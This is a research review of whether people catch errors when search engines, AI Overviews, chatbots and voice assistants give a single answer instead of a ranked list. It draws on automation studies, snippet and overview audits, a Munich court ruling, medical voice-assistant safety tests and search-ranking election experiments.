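*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles, introduced a scale for how much of a decision a machine takes over. In the ten-step version that engineers usually quote, the person gets no help at step 1. The machine offers a complete set of options at step 2, narrows them to a few at step 3 and suggests one at step 4. At the higher steps it also acts, at first only with the person's approval and eventually without informing anyone. A long results list is close to step 2, a shortlist is at step 3, and a chatbot's single answer is at step 4.

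A related distinction is between a status display, which shows the operator what is happening, and a command display, which shows what to do. Crocoll and Coury (1990) compared status information with recommendations in decision aids. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested both kinds of display on pilots dealing with ice. Pilots need help with ice because its effects on an aircraft's performance and control are difficult to sense, as Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) explain in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*.

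Sarter and Schroeder had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display and nine had a command display. Both displays helped when they were accurate, but when they were inaccurate, pilots performed worse than those with no aid, especially with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder suggest that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

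For the nurse's number, "Call this number" would be a command. A reply explaining that each insurer runs its own line, and listing the insurers with their numbers, would be closer to a status display. It could also contain a wrong number, but the caller would have to decide which number to call and would have some information for deciding.

However, more human involvement is not always better. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) found that people and a machine did worse when they generated options together than when either did so alone. It also found that people were more aware of the situation when the machine chose among the options.

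Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments and ranked the systems in each by degree of automation, which increases when a machine moves from gathering information to choosing actions, or does more of either job. People using more automated systems tended to perform better in routine operation (a correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1) but worse when the automation failed and they had to take over (−0.34).

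Both correlations were stronger, at 0.68 and −0.90, in the six experiments that compared aids providing information with aids choosing an action. These included Crocoll and Coury's and Sarter and Schroeder's. The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown.

A breakdown also differs from a wrong answer because people generally know they must take over when an aid stops working, and the difficulty is doing the job themselves again. Onnasch and colleagues' measure of situation awareness comes closer to measuring whether people catch errors, since it included omission and commission errors. Situation awareness fell as automation increased, but the correlation was only −0.29 and barely significant, and the relationship was reversed in two of the 11 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss this analysis,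 doubt that experiments of this kind can predict performance in any reasonably complex system.

### From the cockpit to the chat window

Time pressure probably makes missed errors more common, but people miss plenty without it. Pilots handling ice have little time and several things to do at once, whereas someone reading a chatbot's reply can usually stop and think, which should make errors easier to catch. But Layton's pilots sat at a desktop computer with only the route to plan, and some still chose the bad one. People also missed errors in Møller and colleagues' experiment, where they used an AI assistant to answer questions about short videos, without the demands of flying.

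Expertise may matter less than one would expect. The "pilots" in Skitka's simulator were undergraduates with a few minutes' practice, which makes them fairly similar to ordinary chatbot users. Layton's study used real pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, and found no apparent relationship between experience and performance. But it could easily have missed one, because it had only 30 people spread over three designs.

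The students in the simulator also had instruments that were always right, which chatbot users lack. A person who doubts a chatbot has to spend time finding other evidence and then judge whether it is any better, so the simulator may understate the problem. Wrong advice hurt Sarter and Schroeder's pilots most in unfamiliar icing conditions, and people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know.

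The findings on omission errors are harder to apply to chatbots. In the simulator, students without the aid watched the gauges themselves and missed almost nothing, so the aid clearly made the students who had it less vigilant. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine was probably not monitoring the medical literature beforehand. They may miss a warning that the chatbot leaves out, but they might not have found it without the chatbot either.

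Unlike a pilot reading a warning display, a chatbot's user can ask for the reasons, the alternatives or the strongest case against the answer. Asking takes seconds, so on the cost-benefit account people should do it often, but they need some reason to think of it.

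## What happens when an answer is placed above the search results?

Featured snippets and AI Overviews put an answer above the ranked list of results. Users get a quick answer and can still compare it with the results below, but this helps them catch errors only if they make the comparison.

### A wrong snippet above a balanced list

In *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users' Credibility Judgements*, Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler (2022) asked 96 people in the United Kingdom whether four medical treatments work: antioxidants for female infertility, sealants for tooth decay, melatonin for jet lag and traction for low back pain. The right answers came from Cochrane reviews, which pool the clinical evidence on a treatment. Participants answered, looked at a page of ten search results and answered again.

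Each participant saw four kinds of page. One had only ordinary results. The other three also had a featured snippet on top, which gave the correct answer, the wrong answer or the opposite of what the participant had just said. On every page, half of the results came from documents with the right answer and half from documents with the wrong one.

| Top of the page | Right before | Right after | Confidence after, out of 7 |
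|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary result | 69.8% | 65.6% | 4.4 |
| Correct snippet | 60.4% | 75.0% | 4.9 |
| Wrong snippet | 62.5% | 32.3% | 4.9 |
| Snippet contradicting the participant | 60.4% | 54.2% | 4.6 |

A wrong snippet cut the number of people with the right answer from 60 to 31. It left people as confident as a correct snippet did. People who had been unsure of their first answer were more likely to finish with the wrong one (80%) than those who had been confident (44%).

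The published significance tests seem to count each person ten times, once for every result on the page, and so overstate the certainty of the findings. Working back from the tests gives 33 people who switched from right to wrong after a wrong snippet and four who switched from wrong to right, a difference still far too large to be chance. On pages without a snippet, 14 people switched to the wrong answer and ten to the right one, so the ordinary results had no clear effect.

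When a snippet contradicted their answer, people changed their minds almost as readily for a wrong snippet as for a right one. Of the 58 people who had been right, 29 switched to the snippet's wrong answer. Of the 38 who had been wrong, 23 accepted the correction. People therefore rejected 50% of the wrong snippets (the catch rate) and 39% of the right ones (the false alarm rate). This gives a d', which measures how well they told the two apart, of only about 0.3.

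Participants had to rate the credibility of all ten results, so they can't have overlooked the list the way the students in Skitka's flight simulator probably overlooked their gauges. But the list was evenly split and participants could not open any of the pages, so they had no good way to settle the question. A list that mostly contradicted the snippet might have protected them better.

The credibility ratings help to explain the snippet's influence. On an 11-point scale, people gave snippets an average of 7.8, compared with 6.5 for an ordinary result in the same top position. They found wrong snippets more credible (8.5) than correct ones (6.8). Each treatment had only one wrong passage and one correct passage, so the four wrong ones may simply have been more persuasive. The difference is unlikely to mean that people generally find wrong answers more credible.

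### Snippets about debated topics

In *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes* (2023), Bink, Schwarz and colleagues ran a more natural experiment in which people could click on the results. The 182 participants had mild or neutral views on whether obesity is a disease, whether intellectual property rights should exist or whether students should have to wear uniforms. Each saw a snippet arguing for or against the claim, above nine other results that included both sides.

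People who saw a favorable snippet moved 0.55 points toward agreement on a seven-point scale, while people who saw an unfavorable one moved 0.28 points away. Of 99 people who had not already used the snippet's kind of argument, such as a moral or an economic one, 32% adopted it after seeing the snippet. The researchers would expect one in seven to do so by chance, but that figure may be too low because some kinds of argument come to mind more easily than others.

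Only 17.6% of participants clicked on any result, and more than half of the clicks went to the page the snippet came from. Yet participants' written comments suggest that most had thought about the question. One objected that the snippet did not seem to come from a reputable source.

Bink and colleagues found no significant difference between fast and slow searchers in how often they copied the snippet's arguments. They had expected fast searchers to copy more, but in their sample the slow searchers did (38% against 26.5%). Education made no detectable difference either. The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a moderate effect of time or education, but it doesn't support the idea that only hasty or less educated users copy from the snippet.

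Every page in this experiment had a snippet, so the effect may come partly from the snippet being the top result and not from its box. And on a question with no agreed answer, moving toward the snippet's view isn't a mistake. This experiment is therefore weaker evidence about errors than the medical one, but better evidence that people rarely open the results when they can.

### How often an AI Overview appears, and what it cites

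Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in March and April 2026 for *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. An AI Overview appeared for 13.7% of all queries, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

More than half of the trending queries concerned sports, so 13.7% probably understates how often overviews appear in everyday use. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recorded ordinary people's browsing and found overviews on about 42% of searches. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) entered about 3,600 health questions and got an overview for 96.4% of them.

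The overviews draw on somewhat different sources from the list below them. In the trending-query audit, 29.8% of the websites an overview cited did not appear on the first page of results. For the health questions, overviews cited 44.4% of the pages in the top five results. A reader who scrolls down will therefore find some evidence that the overview didn't cite and can use it to check the answer. The technology site TechSpot reports that a link with the correct information sometimes appears directly after a wrong overview.

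Xu and colleagues also used a language model to split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and check each claim against the pages its overview cited. They found that 11.0% of the claims lacked support. The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of claims, contradicted 2.7% and disagreed with one another on 1.4%. For example, one overview said that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, and readers could not tell from the overview alone that this contradicted a cited page, where the spacecraft was described as only looping around the Moon.

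The 11.0% is probably too high for these queries. The researchers could not collect posts from social media and video sites, which made up about 14% of the citations. If those posts supported every doubtful claim they could have, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also changed between Google writing an overview and the researchers saving the page.

Overviews do worse on harder questions. After correcting for their software's mistakes, Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages supported only 57% of the statements that carried a citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head. The overview said to keep the child awake, which none of its cited pages advised.

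### Unsupported claims and false claims

Checking whether sources support a claim doesn't establish whether it is true, because sources can be wrong and unsupported claims can be right. The AI company Oumi measured both support and accuracy on 1,609 factual questions with known answers. About 91% of the overviews gave the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported by their sources. This is partly because Oumi checked every claim in an overview for support, including extra details, but checked only the main answer for accuracy. Google called the test flawed and said it did not reflect what people search for.

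The health study tested accuracy more strictly. In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues used an LLM to grade 3,474 overviews against checklists that physicians had written for each question. The overviews earned 54.2% of the accuracy points. Most of the lost points were for omissions, and only 11% were for incorrect statements.

For 2,065 of the questions, the physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim for answers to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews made at least one such claim. An example is the advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The 22.2% figure covers only questions where physicians foresaw a particular mistake, so it is not an error rate for health searches in general. The questions also came from a test for chatbots and averaged 44 words, much longer than a typical search.

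Overviews whose sources supported them were no more accurate and complete than the others (a correlation of 0.01), and overviews without citations scored about the same as those with them. So a reader who opened the links only to check whether they matched the overview would have learned little about whether to believe it. Reading the linked page for its own answer could still help. The correlation compares whole overviews, so a source's support for a single claim may be a better guide to whether that claim is accurate.

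The many omissions in overviews are even harder to catch. A reader can check every sentence of an overview against its source and find no errors, yet not discover that the overview left out an important warning.

### The effect on clicks

Agarwal and Sen measured how Google's AI Overviews change what people click on. In January and February 2026, 1,065 people in the United States installed a Chrome extension that recorded their browsing for up to two weeks. The extension randomly assigned them to three groups. It left Google unchanged for the first group, removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap for the second, and sent every search to Google's conversational AI Mode for the third. Over 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure whether there had been one.

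The extension detected when Google would have shown an overview, even if the extension then removed it. This let the researchers compare the same kind of search with and without an overview, across 70,132 searches.

| | Overviews left in place | Overviews removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches that triggered an overview** | | |
| Clicks to outside websites, per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches without any such click | 72% | 54% |
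| **Other searches** | | |
| Clicks to outside websites, per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches without any such click | 50% | 47% |

Overviews reduced clicks by about 38% and made searches about a third more likely to end without a click. The two groups behaved much the same on searches that triggered no overview, where the extension had nothing to remove.

The effect came almost entirely from overviews at the very top of the page, where Google placed more than 80% of them. There, people clicked 0.32 times per search with the overview and 0.60 times without it. When the overview was further down, the figures were 0.68 and 0.69. Google chooses where each overview goes, so the lower ones may answer different kinds of question, and moving overviews down the page might not send people back to the results.

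People who no longer saw overviews were as satisfied with Google as everyone else, reported finding information just as easily, and made about as many searches. This weakens the argument that overviews are a great convenience, at least for desktop users, but it provides no evidence about errors.

In AI Mode, people clicked 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.52 for all searches on ordinary Google. Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory because many people in the AI Mode group removed the extension or bypassed it. Their paper is a preliminary draft.

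In Pew Research Center's 2025 browsing data, people were also less likely to click on a result when an AI summary appeared. Searches with summaries may differ from those without in other ways, since summaries appear more often for questions. The experiment suggests that such differences have a fairly small effect on clicking. With the overviews removed, people clicked nearly as often on searches that would have had one (0.61) as on other searches (0.66).

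### What a missing click says about checking

Agnoli and colleagues cite Pew for the claim that people rarely check an overview against its sources. Clicks are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Without an overview, people have no AI answer to check and open websites mostly to find an answer. Much of the fall in clicks when an overview appears may therefore come from people who no longer need to open a page to get an answer, rather than people who would otherwise have verified one.

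People can also check an overview without clicking, by comparing it with the descriptions of the results below it or by searching again with different words. Someone who does open a cited page may only want more detail. Even with the overviews removed, 54% of these searches ended without a click, so not clicking is not necessarily careless.

The click rate limits how often people can catch an overview's errors by comparing it with a full web page. With an overview on the page, only 28% of searches led to an outside website. If people click equally often whether the overview is right or wrong, they check at most 28% of wrong overviews this way, and probably far fewer, because many clicks have other purposes.

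People might click more often when an answer looks wrong, which would raise that ceiling. Agarwal and Sen did not record which overviews contained errors, so their experiment cannot show whether this happens. In Møller and colleagues' video experiment, people did check more when their assistant was deceptive, but most still did not check. A similar test with real overviews would need to record clicks separately for correct and incorrect overviews.

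### Should users have to check the links?

A German court has considered whether Google can leave this checking to its users. Two Munich publishers complained about AI Overviews that associated them with scams and subscription traps. The overviews appeared when someone searched for the company with the German word for "scam", a search that Google's autocomplete suggested. According to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026), the court found that the system had confused the publishers with other, disreputable companies. A leading search term may make such errors more likely. The Australian research center ADM+S found that overviews sometimes reinforce conspiracy theories that the search terms suggest.

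LG München I (2026), a judgment dated May 28, treats an overview as Google's own content. The legal protections for search engines and hosting services therefore do not apply, and Google is directly liable for false claims. The court rejected Google's argument that it was automatically displaying other people's information and so was liable only once someone had alerted it to an obvious violation.

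According to the trade site PPC Land, that conclusion rests on three arguments: overviews are worded differently from their sources, they contain claims that appear in no source, and treating them as search results would leave victims of false claims without a legal remedy.

The court also rejected Google's argument that users were responsible for checking the results themselves, as The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports. The court knew users could check, because its judgment describes the link symbols that open a list of sources for each part of an overview.

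The court's position on checking seems reasonable given the evidence on clicks. If an overview falsely calls a publisher a scam, most readers will probably never open a page that could correct it. Those who do may have to read every cited page to find that none contains the accusation.

The ruling is a temporary injunction and is not final. It forbids Google from repeating specific claims about the two publishers, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court rejected part of the publishers' request. In mid-June, So reported that Google was set to appeal.

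## Are spoken answers harder to check?

A reader who doubts an AI Overview can reread it, compare it with the results below or open a link. Someone using a smart speaker without a screen can't do any of these things. The device sets the pace, so the listener can't skim the answer or look back at what was said. To compare two answers, the listener has to remember the first while hearing the second.

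For the caller who wants an advice nurse, a shortlist of four labeled phone numbers would fit on four lines of a screen, but read aloud, the numbers alone come to 40 digits. A single number is much easier to follow, which helps explain why smart speakers usually give only one answer. *Towards Detecting and Mitigating Cognitive Bias in Spoken Conversational Search* (2024) points out that people who won't sit through a long spoken answer may ask for a shorter one, which can introduce bias.

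### The same words, read and heard

In *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, Gaiser and Utz (2024) ran two online experiments with 399 and 398 people in Germany to isolate the effect of speech. Half of the participants read answers laid out like a search engine's results, and half heard a smart speaker's voice read the same words. Both groups got only one answer to each question. Three of the six answers contained false information, such as advice to feed a wolf, and participants rated each answer's credibility from 1 to 7.

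False answers lost less credibility when people heard them than when they read them. In the first experiment, false answers scored 0.57 points below accurate ones in writing and 0.36 points below them aloud. In the second, the differences were 0.50 and 0.31. Accurate answers scored about the same in both formats, which suggests that listeners were worse at telling the two kinds apart, not simply more trusting. But accurate answers scored close to 6 in writing, so speech had less room to raise their scores. Anderl and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared a voice assistant with an encyclopedia.

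Speech had a small effect compared with people's general credulity, since even written false answers averaged more than 5 out of 7. In the first experiment, people who found a topic relevant to their lives distinguished less between accurate and false answers, the opposite of what Gaiser and Utz had predicted. Participants rated the answers but never had to accept or reject them, so the experiments don't measure how often people catch errors.

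Utz offers two explanations, neither of which the experiments tested. One is that people in conversation assume that what they hear is true and don't ask for sources. The other is that speech is harder to process than text, which a reader can go back over to find inconsistencies. Si and colleagues' participants most often caught ChatGPT's errors by noticing that it had contradicted itself, and contradictions are presumably harder to notice when listening.

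### Listening to a list

A voice assistant could read out several results and let the user choose. In *Supporting Voice-Based Natural Language Interactions for Information Seeking Tasks of Various Complexity* (2021), Vtyurina tested how well 69 people online and 36 in a laboratory could do this. For each question, participants got five Google results in random order, as text or as audio clips, and picked the most useful, second most useful and least useful. The results came from positions 1, 5, 10, 50 and 100 in Google's ranking, so some were probably much better than others. The clips typically lasted 16 seconds, so hearing all five took well over a minute, and listeners could not pause or skip within a clip.

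With audio, people's choices matched Google's order slightly less often, by about one match in every six lists. The published test probably overstates how certain this difference is, because it seems to draw samples of 1,000 from only 100 to 140 tasks per format. People were not significantly worse at identifying Google's top result with audio.

People did have to work harder with audio. On a 100-point scale, the median rating for mental demand rose from 32.5 with text to 55 with audio, and the median for frustration from 20 to 40. Sixteen of the 36 people in the laboratory complained that they couldn't skim the audio. One said, "I feel like this is the only chance I'm listening to it".

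People can therefore choose from a short spoken list if they concentrate. But these participants were sitting down to do just that, and many people use a voice assistant because they are driving or cooking. The participants also judged which results looked useful, not which were false.

### Medical questions to older assistants

In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (2018), Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues gave 54 people medical problems to put to Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant in their own words. In one problem, the participant had asthma and a nut allergy, was on a blood thinner, and wanted to know what to take for a headache. Participants then said what they would do based on the answers, and an internist and a pharmacist judged the worst harm that could result.

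| | Tasks | Ended in an action | Potentially harmful | Potentially fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siri, on a tablet | 129 | 100 | 27 | 18 |
| Google Assistant, on a speaker | 129 | 57 | 20 | 7 |
| Alexa, on a speaker | 136 | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 394 | 168 | 49 | 27 |

About 29% of the actions could have caused harm. Alexa led to the fewest of these only because it rarely gave people anything they could act on.

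Bickmore and colleagues traced the error in 44 of the harmful cases, attributing 13 to the assistant alone, 20 to the user alone and 11 to both. Most often, the user left out part of the problem and then acted on a correct answer to the incomplete question (nine cases). In another seven, the user asked a complete question and acted on an incomplete answer. The researchers blamed the length of a spoken answer in only one case, although listening may have contributed to some of the others.

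Some of the errors now look dated. One participant asked Siri how many drinks were safe while taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the participant concluded that it was fine to drink until then.

The tests ran from December 2017 to February 2018, and the researchers deliberately wrote problems beyond the assistants' abilities. The harm rates are therefore weak evidence about assistants that run on current LLMs, which understand such questions far better. Users' habit of leaving out information is more likely to have continued, and even an excellent model can't allow for a blood thinner the user hasn't mentioned unless it asks.

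### The answer bot effect

In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured how far a single biased answer can change people's votes. Their participants were Americans who knew almost nothing about Australian politics. The participants read neutral biographies of two candidates for prime minister and said who they would vote for. They then got biased information and chose again.

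In one experiment, 177 people used a simulated search engine with balanced results, and 119 of them also saw an answer box above the results, which favored one candidate. In another, 1,138 people clicked on questions that a simulated Alexa answered aloud. One spoken answer said that Scott Morrison wanted a stronger relationship with the United States, while Bill Shorten wanted to keep increasing trade with Russia and China. Other participants heard the same answer with the names swapped.

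Epstein and colleagues report the percentage increase in votes for the favored candidate. An increase of 40% does not mean that 40 people in 100 changed their minds, so the last column converts the figures for a group that starts out evenly split.

| Biased information | Increase in votes | Votes out of 100, starting from 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer box above balanced results | 38.6% | 69 |
| One spoken answer | 43.8% | 72 |
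| Four spoken answers | 59.5% | 80 |
| Six spoken answers | 65.8% | 83 |

Few people noticed the bias in a single spoken answer. When the researchers asked whether anything had bothered them, 4.9% mentioned it after one answer, compared with 23.5% after four and 40.7% after six. Repetition made the bias easier to notice but also more effective. A further experiment with 421 people used search results that were already biased. Adding an answer box with the same bias made no significant difference to votes, but people clicked on 21% fewer results.

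These are large effects, but participants had little other information. Someone who has just read two neutral biographies and then learns of a policy difference has good reason to change their vote. Since the researchers swapped the names, at least one version of each contradictory answer had to be false, but people who only heard the simulated Alexa couldn't find out which. The experiment therefore shows how much people rely on an answer they can't check, but it didn't test how well they check answers when they have the means to.

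The results also don't show that speech persuades better than writing, because no group read the spoken answers as text. The answer boxes were written, but they concerned a different election and mostly just asserted that one candidate was better.

### Voice conversations with LLMs

Several newer experiments use spoken conversations with LLMs, but they measure persuasion, trust or mood rather than error detection. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 616 people talk with an LLM about the merits of feminism. When the model took a side, people's opinions moved toward that side, and they moved further when the model argued for feminism. Every conversation was spoken, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the voice from the effect of the arguments.

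In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), LLMs changed people's minds in both text and audio. However, the audio group had only 24 people, and they could also read a transcript, so the study didn't test the main disadvantage of speech, which is that listeners can't reread it. *Future You* (2025) found no significant differences in trust or persuasion when people met an AI version of their future self as text, a voice or an avatar, but with roughly 23 people per group, it could have missed small or moderate differences. A larger trial, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), randomly assigned people to use voice or text versions of ChatGPT for a month. 981 people finished it, but its questionnaires measured their emotional state rather than their ability to catch errors.

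These four studies do not show whether people miss more of a current model's errors when they hear its answers than when they read them. A direct test would give people the same answers, with the same known errors, in speech and in writing. It would also need to let them ask follow-up questions, because a listener who can ask aloud where a claim came from has a way to check it that Gaiser and Utz's participants lacked.

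### What might help a listener

Naming the source aloud has some experimental support. Gaiser and Utz randomly attributed each answer to a reputable source such as a public authority, to a less reputable one such as a lifestyle magazine, or to nobody. These are the average credibility ratings from their first experiment:

| Source | Read | Heard |
|---|---|---|
| Reputable | 5.65 | 5.80 |
| Less reputable | 5.30 | 5.40 |
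| None given | 5.37 | 5.79 |

In the first experiment, listeners found answers with no source as credible as answers from reputable sources, while readers found them about as credible as answers from poor sources. In the second experiment, both groups found unattributed answers as credible as those from reputable sources, so the difference between the formats was no longer significant.

Listeners believe an answer less when they hear that it comes from a weak source, so a voice assistant that leaves out the source's name makes such answers more believable. Because the researchers attached sources at random, listeners in this experiment couldn't use the names to tell which answers were false. In everyday use, the names would help to the extent that weak sources are wrong more often. Vtyurina recommends making the source clear, but some of Vtyurina's participants found web addresses irritating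 to listen to. One participant suggested just saying "NASA" or "Wikipedia".

Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021) tested two other remedies in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*. One was a disclaimer that the information was no substitute for a doctor's advice. Each of 32 people asked simulated assistants four medication questions. Every answer gave harmful advice, and half ended with the disclaimer. People said they would contact a health professional after 19 of the 64 answers with the disclaimer and four of the 64 without it. But some participants found that the disclaimer made the answer more confusing, and others said they would stop taking it seriously if they heard it every time. It was also a general caution rather than a statement of doubt about a particular answer. Since every answer was harmful, the experiment can't show whether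 people would have been just as wary of good advice.

The assistants also repeated each question before answering it, either accurately or in a garbled form. People said they would follow the harmful advice in 33 of 64 cases after an accurate repetition and in 21 of 64 after a garbled one. The evidence is weak, because the reported p-value of 0.04 appears to come from a one-sided test. Still, it suggests that people take being understood as a sign that the answer is right. Current LLMs rarely garble a question, so repeating it would now mostly reassure people, whether or not the answer was right.

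The evidence on offering a second answer is only indirect. For some participants, Epstein and colleagues made the second of the four or six spoken answers favor the other candidate. With four answers, the effect on votes barely changed (59.2% instead of 59.5%), but the share of people who noticed any bias fell from 23.5% to 5.1%. With six, the effect on votes fell from 65.8% to 50.0%, and the share who noticed fell from 40.7% to 7.1%. An occasional opposing view therefore seems to make a biased assistant sound fair. But the opposing answer concerned a different question, so it didn't contradict anything people had heard. A second answer to the same question might make listeners more suspicious.

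Sending links to a screen would restore much of what people lose when an answer is only spoken. Siri did this in 2018, and participants trusted it most, partly because they could see its links and what it had heard. Yet 27% of the actions they took after using it were potentially harmful, compared with 35% for Google Assistant on a speaker, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two assistants also differed in many other ways, so comparing them is a poor test of the screen's effect.

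A screen is also of little use to someone who is driving, and may be dangerous. Vtyurina and colleagues built VERSE, a prototype for blind people that combines a voice assistant with a screen reader (software that reads out what is on a screen). Vtyurina's other proposals include indicating how long a result will last and using pauses or changes of pitch to separate the source from the content. These proposals came from interviews about what made listening difficult, and Vtyurina did not test whether they help people catch errors.

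## When do ranked lists mislead?

A ranked list can help people only if they compare its items and the items differ in a useful way. Yet most worries about single answers, spoken or written, rest on the assumption that a ranked list would protect people better.

### Taking the top result

Someone who takes the first result without considering the rest is in effect using a single answer. *In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) tested how far people do this by tracking college students' eye movements as they searched with Google. The researchers secretly varied the order of the results, so that one group saw Google's own ranking, another saw it with the top two results swapped, and a third saw all the results in reverse.

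Clicks on the top result alone would not show whether people trusted the ranking, because Google's top result is often the best one and people may click it on its merits. So the researchers also needed a measure of relevance that didn't depend on rank. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) appears to describe the same experiment and explain how they measured relevance. Judges who had not taken part ordered the results' descriptions (title, extract and web address) by how promising they looked. If students chose purely by relevance, they should have picked the more promising of the top two results equally often whether it came first or second.

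They did not. These are the cases in which a student clicked on exactly one of the top two results, combining the groups with the normal and swapped orders:

| Result the judges preferred | Student clicked the first | Student clicked the second |
|---|---|---|
| The first | 34 | 2 |
| The second | 15 | 9 |

Students chose the preferred result 94% of the time when it was listed first, but only 38% of the time when it was listed second. They probably hadn't overlooked it, since an earlier group of students looked at the first and second descriptions almost equally often.

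Students who got the reversed list looked at more descriptions and clicked on results further down, at an average position of 4.0 compared with 2.7 for the normal list. But Pan and colleagues report that this extra scrutiny did not raise their success rate to that of the other students. When the researchers asked afterwards, none of the students had suspected any manipulation.

This part of the experiment had only 22 students, and the published test treats their clicks as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The judges also disagreed in about one comparison in six, so some students who clicked on the "worse" result may have had a different opinion. Following Google's ranking is also reasonable, because the ranking is evidence of relevance. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* suggests that people learn this habit from everyday searches. Most of these are for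 simple facts, which the top result usually gets right, and people then apply the habit to questions that have no simple answer.

*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, by Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, describes a 2016 replication in Germany that found less deference. It gave 25 students normal, swapped or reversed lists. Where the students looked depended more on position than on relevance, but their clicks depended much more on relevance. Google's top result received about 80% of first clicks in its usual place and about 50% at the bottom of the list. However, most of the students were studying library science or a similar subject. They also rated the results' relevance themselves after each task, and may have rated a result more highly because they had chosen it.

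Position bias, the tendency to favor items near the top of a list, is real but not overwhelming, and it matters most when the right answer is far down. Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, found that people searched longer and succeeded less often when the result they needed was low on the first page of results, especially if they were looking for information rather than a particular website.

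### When most of the list is wrong

Reading the whole list does not help much if most of it is wrong. In *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions* (2017), Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues asked 60 students whether each of ten medical treatments helps, does not help or has inconclusive evidence. Each student answered for two treatments without search results. For each of the other eight, they saw a page of ten results and could open any of them. On each page, either eight results were right and two were wrong, or the reverse.

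| | Right answers | Opposite of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| No search results | 43% | 20% |
| Eight of ten results wrong | 23% | 38% |
| Eight of ten results right | 65% | 10% |

The remaining answers were "inconclusive", which Pogacar and colleagues counted as incorrect because every treatment in the experiment either worked or didn't. The last column, the share of people who believed the opposite of the truth, is therefore the better measure of harm. A mostly wrong list nearly doubled that share, so people who saw one would have done better not to search.

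Position bias does not explain this finding, as students seem to have gone along with the majority of results on the page and not just the top one. The researchers put the first correct result either at the top or in third place. On the mostly wrong pages, students were right 23% of the time in both cases. If they had simply believed the top result, they would have done well whenever it was correct. On the mostly right pages, they scored 70% with a correct result on top and 59% with one in third place, a difference that was not statistically significant.

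Four of the ten treatments also appeared in Bink and colleagues' experiment with featured snippets. On those four, about 25% of Pogacar's students were right after seeing a mostly wrong list, compared with 32% of Bink's participants after a wrong snippet. The two experiments differed in many ways, but the mostly wrong list was no safer than the wrong snippet.

With the mostly wrong pages, students who said they knew a lot about a treatment got 34% right, compared with 20% for the others. Students opened an average of 3.7 results before right decisions and 3.0 before harmful ones. Reading more may have protected them, or more careful students may have both read more and decided better.

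The experiment was artificial in some respects. Students could not search again, and when the researchers found too few pages saying that a treatment doesn't work, they used pages that only listed its harms. But the 80% tilt was realistic. Pogacar and colleagues cite White and Hassan, who found that about 81% of a major search engine's top ten results for treatments said the treatment helped.

### Rankings and votes

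A ranking can also influence people when there is no right answer to find. Epstein and Robertson (2015; reprinted in Epstein, 2023) had people research election candidates on a mock search engine that ranked pages higher if they favored one candidate. In one experiment, more than 2,000 Americans read about an Australian election they knew little about. The number who said they would vote for the favored candidate rose by 37.1%. In a group that started evenly split, that would raise the candidate's votes from 50 to about 69 out of 100.

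Only 8.6% of people who saw biased rankings showed awareness of the bias, and they were no less swayed by it. Their votes for the favored candidate rose by 45.0%, compared with 36.3% among the rest, although that difference could easily be due to chance. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* suggests that people may trust what computers produce too much.

Epstein and Robertson then tested 2,150 undecided voters in India during the 2014 national election. These people knew the candidates well, and the effect was much smaller. Before searching, 728 preferred the candidate their results would favor, and afterwards 805 did. The net gain of 77 people was a 10.6% increase in that candidate's support, but only 3.6% of all participants.

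Some of the larger figures from this research deserve more skepticism. Zweig notes in *Watching the watchers* that Epstein has told the press that rankings can shift as many as 80% of voters in some demographic groups. In the American experiment, the 80% figure is for moderate Republicans, with a margin of error of plus or minus 17.5 points. The paper on the experiment describes its demographic groups as overlapping and somewhat arbitrary, and the highest of many such figures will usually be an overestimate. The paper also reports that the effect in India rises from 10.6% to 19.8% when the 56 people who moved away from the favored candidate are left out. Leaving out people because they moved in the opposite direction will make almost any effect look larger.

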